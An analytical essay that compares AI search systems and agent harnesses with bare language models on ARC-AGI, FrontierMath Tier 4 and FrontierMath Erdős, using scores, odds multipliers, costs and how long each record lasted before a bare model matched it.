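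Imbue's evaluator is less reliable than FunSearch's because it can check a program only against the example pairs. In one puzzle, every example has a red dividing line with a pattern to its left. One of the new grids has a yellow line instead, and another has a green line with the pattern on its right. A program that looks for a red line would get every example right but fail on these two grids. Imbue therefore bases 90% of a program's score on the examples, 7% on another model's judgement of how well the program will work on the new grids, and 3% on simplicity.

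In bin packing, the evaluator measures exactly what the user wants, but on ARC the search also depends on how well the model picks out the natural rule. A better model may therefore help more on ARC than in a discovery project with a good evaluator.

### The same systems with newer models

In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call loops of this kind the defining theme of the 2025 competition. Several builders have since run their loops with more than one model.

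Jeremy Berman's first system used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (*How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*). ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* confirms that it scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1, the easier first version of the test. In September 2025, Berman reported 79.6% with xAI's Grok-4 (*How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*). He kept the evolutionary design but had the model write instructions in English instead of Python, so the new model doesn't account for the whole 26-point gain. Grok-4 alone scored 66.7%, according to Kellogg (2025, *Bluesky Thread*), which is 13 points above Berman's first system and 13 below his new one.

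The start-up Poetiq built its system on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize (2025) verified a score of 54% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31% for Gemini 3 Pro alone. A month later, Poetiq reported 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* gives 52.9% for that model alone. Both the bare score and Poetiq's score rose by a little over 20 points, as expected if the system inherits its model's gains. But the 75% comes from the public puzzles, and The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq also changed its prompt and code.

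Two other companies ran cleaner comparisons on the public puzzles. Imbue tested three models with the same framework and prompts, though it ran Gemini 3 Flash on an earlier version of the code. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) also covers three models. Symbolica's agent writes and runs code and can hand parts of the puzzle to copies of itself.

The table compares the scores of bare models and search systems on ARC-AGI-2. The last column uses odds, the ratio of solved puzzles to unsolved ones, because a strong model has few percentage points left to gain. Poetiq's system raised the odds from 31:69 to 54:46, a factor of 2.6.

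| System | Base model | Model alone | With the system | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berman | Grok-4 | 16.0% | 29.4% | 2.2 |
| Poetiq | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 54% | 2.6 |
| Symbolica | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.2% | 49.6% | 2.5 |
| Symbolica | GPT-5.2 | 59.8% | 70.3% | 1.6 |
| Symbolica | Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.0% | 85.3% | 1.5 |
| Imbue | Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | 3.7 |
| Imbue | Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | 3.1 |
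| Imbue | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | 2.6 |

GPT-5.2's score without Symbolica's agent covers only 107 of the 120 puzzles. On all 120 it was 53.3%, which would raise the multiplier to 2.1.

Every system scored higher than its base model, so the search helped. But in both Imbue's and Symbolica's tests, the models ranked in the same order with the search as without it. This link between the base model's performance and the system's is much closer than the one Zhang and colleagues found on single tasks in their fifteen-model study, perhaps because an ARC score averages over 120 puzzles.

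Switching to a newer model could also improve results more than adding search did. Symbolica's agent multiplied Opus 4.5's odds of success by 2.5, whereas replacing bare Opus 4.5 with bare Opus 4.6 multiplied them by nearly ten. Opus 4.6 was also allowed more reasoning, which accounts for part of that gain. Bare Opus 4.6 did better than Symbolica's agent with GPT-5.2 and cost less, at $3.81 per puzzle compared with $5.03.

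In both companies' tests, search added less as the model got stronger, even when the gain was measured in odds. Oved and colleagues also found that the value of search depends heavily on the model. But the decline may be due more to the puzzles than to the models, since the puzzles a strong model still fails are probably the hardest in the set. The differences are also small in absolute terms. Imbue's gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro was about eight puzzles.

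### How quickly bare models caught up

The record for search systems on ARC-AGI-2 rose again in early 2026. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports a verified score of 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle. Land's system generates up to 29 answers by reasoning in text, images and code, and stops early if they agree. Three judges, each a call to a language model, then read all the reasoning together and choose the two most convincing answers. Choosing answers this way solved seven more of the public puzzles than a majority vote would have.

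Land developed the design on earlier models in 2025, then assembled the final version with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. He found that repeatedly refining an answer made results worse because the candidates became too alike. Berman's system also relied mostly on fresh attempts (30 of its 40 candidates). A good part of these systems' gains therefore comes from sampling and selection, not evolution.

The table shows how soon a bare model matched each record.

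| Search system | Score | Bare model that caught up | Score | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berman with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (ARC-AGI-1) | 53.6% | o3-preview | 75.7% | two weeks |
| Berman with Grok-4 (ARC-AGI-2) | 29.4% | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | under three months |
| Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro (ARC-AGI-2) | 54% | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | six weeks at most |
| Land with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 (ARC-AGI-2) | 72.9% | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | nine days |

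These times are approximate. Gemini 3 Pro's score was public by 5 December 2025, when ARC Prize published its analysis of the year, and GPT-5.2 Pro's score was public by the start of 2026. The nine days are counted from the date of Land's paper, 3 February 2026, to Google's announcement on 12 February.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough idea of how long such leads should last. A rise from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI multiplies the odds of success by 16 and corresponds to about 13 points on the index. At that rate, multiplying the odds by 2.6 corresponds to about 4.5 points, or four months of general progress. The multipliers in the earlier table, from 1.5 to 3.7, correspond to two to five months.

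The actual leads were mostly shorter. Building a harness takes time, so the base model may already be several months old when a record appears. Bare scores on ARC-AGI-2 also rose far faster than the rate used in this calculation, from 31% to 84.6% in about three months.

A search system can reach a milestone only a few weeks before a bare model does. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates that the average participant in ARC Prize's trials would score 53% or less. Poetiq's system passed that level in late 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro passed it without a search system weeks later. The date when AI crossed the human average on these puzzles is therefore nearly the same whichever result is used.

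Search systems' leads over bare models may last longer near the top of the scale. Imbue reported 95.1% in February 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5% in July, and OpenAI reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra in September, seven months after Imbue's result. But Imbue's score is from the public puzzles and is unverified, because ARC Prize had stopped evaluating community entries. The difference between 92.5% and 95.1% is also only about three puzzles in 120, so the seven-month gap is weak evidence of a longer lead.

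Search systems were sometimes cheaper than bare models. When Poetiq set its record, it scored 54% at $30.57 per puzzle, while the best bare model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, scored 45% at $77.16, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). Deep Think is a version of Gemini that reasons at great length. But its February version scored nearly 12 points more than Land's system at about a third of the cost, $13.62 per puzzle.

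### Search and training inside the bare model

Deep Think shows why "bare" is a loose term. On one puzzle that both versions solved, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and Deep Think used 138,000. ARC Prize regards such long reasoning as a form of refinement, in which the model proposes a rule, checks it and tries again. ARC Prize also expects providers to build general versions of today's external refinement loops into their own systems. A bare model may therefore overtake a search system partly because it now does the searching itself.

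The laboratories may also have trained their models on ARC material. When ARC Prize tested Deep Think, its prompt didn't mention ARC or explain which number stood for which colour, yet the model used the correct colours in its reasoning. ARC Prize concludes that the training data contained a lot of ARC material, and that this probably helps models even on the unpublished puzzles. It can't tell how much this helps, or whether the developers included the material deliberately. Domain training may therefore explain part of the rapid rise in bare models' scores, and progress could be slower in fields that developers pay less attention to.

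With specialist training, even a small model can compete with a leading general one. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters and repeatedly revises its own answer, scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Kellogg's list gives 35.7% and 8.6% for Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's leading models of 2025. The winner of the 2025 competition, another specially trained system, scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per puzzle. By early 2026, general models scored far higher than both specialist systems.

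ARC-AGI-3, the game-playing version, provides the strongest evidence that the harness still matters with a leading model. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one called Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* attributes the gap to the harness alone. In the standard harness, the model carries forward notes that it has chosen to keep. Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

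The gain from better models was also very large. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. If ARC Prize had also tested GPT-5.5 with the Provider Adapter harness, the results would show whether better memory helps any model or only one that already understands the games. Better memory seems more likely to help a model that has something useful to remember. In that case, the effects of model and harness would multiply, and neither would account for a fixed share of the final score.

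Neither harness is a search system like AlphaEvolve, because neither keeps a population of candidates or selects among them. But AlphaEvolve also has to choose which past work to show its model, and a poor choice could hide the benefit of upgrading the model.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of the standard FrontierMath collection. Its problems are research-level, but each has a definite answer that a program can check. In May 2026, Google's AI co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) in a test that Epoch AI ran without showing the developers the problems. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system in which agents divide up a mathematical project, draft proofs, search the literature and review each other's work.

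Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, so the co-mathematician's lead over bare models lasted at most four months. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the collection in June, between the two tests, leaving 43 problems in Tier 4. The co-mathematician also ran in its own set-up instead of Epoch AI's usual one. If all 23 problems it solved stayed in the set, its score would rise from 48% to 53%. It could be higher still if some of its correct answers were marked wrong under the old answer key. Corrections of that size would still leave it far behind Astra.

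The 48% score is for the whole system, including its base model. To measure what the agents added, Epoch AI would need to test the same Gemini model alone, with the same computing budget. Without that comparison, the gap between the co-mathematician and Astra could reflect a better model, more computation or both.

The co-mathematician's developers identify the model as a weak point. The agents that review a proof sometimes can't agree with the one that wrote it, and they keep rejecting its revisions until the reasoning becomes nonsense. The developers have reduced this problem but not solved it. They also find that current models are far worse than people at deciding what to do when a plan fails. A stronger base model might therefore improve the harness's decisions as well as the proofs, much as a new model would in AgentDiscover.

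### Five models on 68 open problems

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, comes closest to a model swap on open problems. Bloom keeps a catalogue of the hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. He chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open, taking only those whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal if a person had found it. The model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof uses.

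All five models worked in the same harness, which gave them a command line, mathematical software, an offline library of 476,000 papers and the ability to delegate work to other agents. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The harness does not run an evolutionary search and provides no graded scores for the model to improve, so the comparison measures the model's effect in a general agent, not in a loop like AlphaEvolve's.

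A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra probably has an advantage, but two solutions are too few to be certain from these scores alone. If Astra and Sol were equally good, and each solution came from one of them at random, both would come from Astra about a quarter of the time. If all five models were equally good, both would come from Astra about 4% of the time.

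Repeated attempts make it much clearer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports further trials with Astra, some with larger budgets or a different agent set-up:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
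| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra's two successes in the main test were on problems 74 and 126. Not counting those two runs, it solved these problems in all eight of its attempts, while the four other models failed in all eight attempts they made between them. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a split this extreme in Astra's favour would happen about once in 13,000 times. Larger budgets don't explain the difference, because each of Astra's solutions to these problems cost less than $300. The newer model could reliably solve these two problems at that price, which the other four probably couldn't do.

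This is good evidence for the weak claim but can't support the strong one, because we can't tell from four scores of zero whether GPT-5.6 Sol came any closer than GPT-5.5. An easier set of open problems, of which every model could solve a few, would be a more useful test of the strong claim.

The budget also affected the result. Epoch AI didn't know Astra's prices during the test and charged it at Sol's rates, which were about half as high. Astra's unsuccessful attempts therefore went over the limit by accident and cost between $545 and $572 each. Astra also disproved problem 1 after passing the limit, at a cost of $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded that solution from the score. Nearly doubling the limit would have raised the count from two to three.

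More search found more solutions, but with quickly diminishing returns. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. That is about $44,000 per conjecture solved, although some of the money was spent solving the same ones again. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed.

Epoch AI made these extra attempts only with Astra. Sol might also solve problem 126 with $3,000 instead of $300, in which case the upgrade would have saved money without making anything new possible. The search hypothesis predicts this, and the published runs don't rule it out. But Sol was already getting about twice as many tokens per dollar, so a modest budget increase probably wouldn't be enough.

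The harness may matter less here than on ARC-AGI-3. Adamczewski and Bloom report that on OEIS Open, another collection of unsolved conjectures, neither the more elaborate agent nor the library of papers improved on the results of a basic agent with minimal tools. They kept both in case future models could make better use of them.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from the more than 700 AI-written proofs that OpenAI released that month. Those solutions don't add to the comparison between models, because they were produced outside the benchmark's fixed harness and budget, but they do suggest rapid progress.

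Older models may also be more capable than first attempts suggest. In August, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable then proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. By then it was public knowledge that the problem had a solution, which is itself a useful hint. AlphaEvolve improved greatly on Nikodym sets once its prompt included the fact that a better construction existed. Part of a new model's apparent lead may therefore come from being the first one anyone tried on the right problem.

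### Google's teams of agents

Google has also applied teams of general-purpose agents to open problems. Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity's /teamwork*, published in November 2026, presents results in mathematics, chemistry, systems software and machine learning. Antigravity is Google's environment for running agents. Human experts took part in all of the work, so the results don't measure what the agents could do alone.

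One project concerned the magnetic fields that hold hot gas in place inside experimental fusion reactors. In 1967, the physicist Harold Grad made a conjecture about which three-dimensional fields can be in equilibrium. In September 2026, Matt Landreman of the University of Maryland published exact solutions that contradicted it, with help from GPT-6 Astra Pro. All of his solutions had a certain symmetry. He and three colleagues then used agents running on Gemini 4 Argon to look for solutions without that symmetry.

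The agents found promising candidates within hours by adding a parameter that breaks the symmetry, and the researchers checked the derivations. TechRadar's *'It's over, AI won'* reports that Landreman's earlier work had already contradicted the conjecture, although its headline credits Gemini with shattering it. Gemini extended a known result, which is easier than finding the first counterexample.

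TechRadar does not report any run of the same agents with an earlier Gemini model, or any run of Astra Pro in Google's harness. The speed of the result could therefore be due to Argon, the team of agents, or the solutions Landreman already had. Google could separate the effects of the first two by giving the same agents the same starting material with Gemini 3.7 Flash instead of Argon, and then giving Argon the problem without the team.
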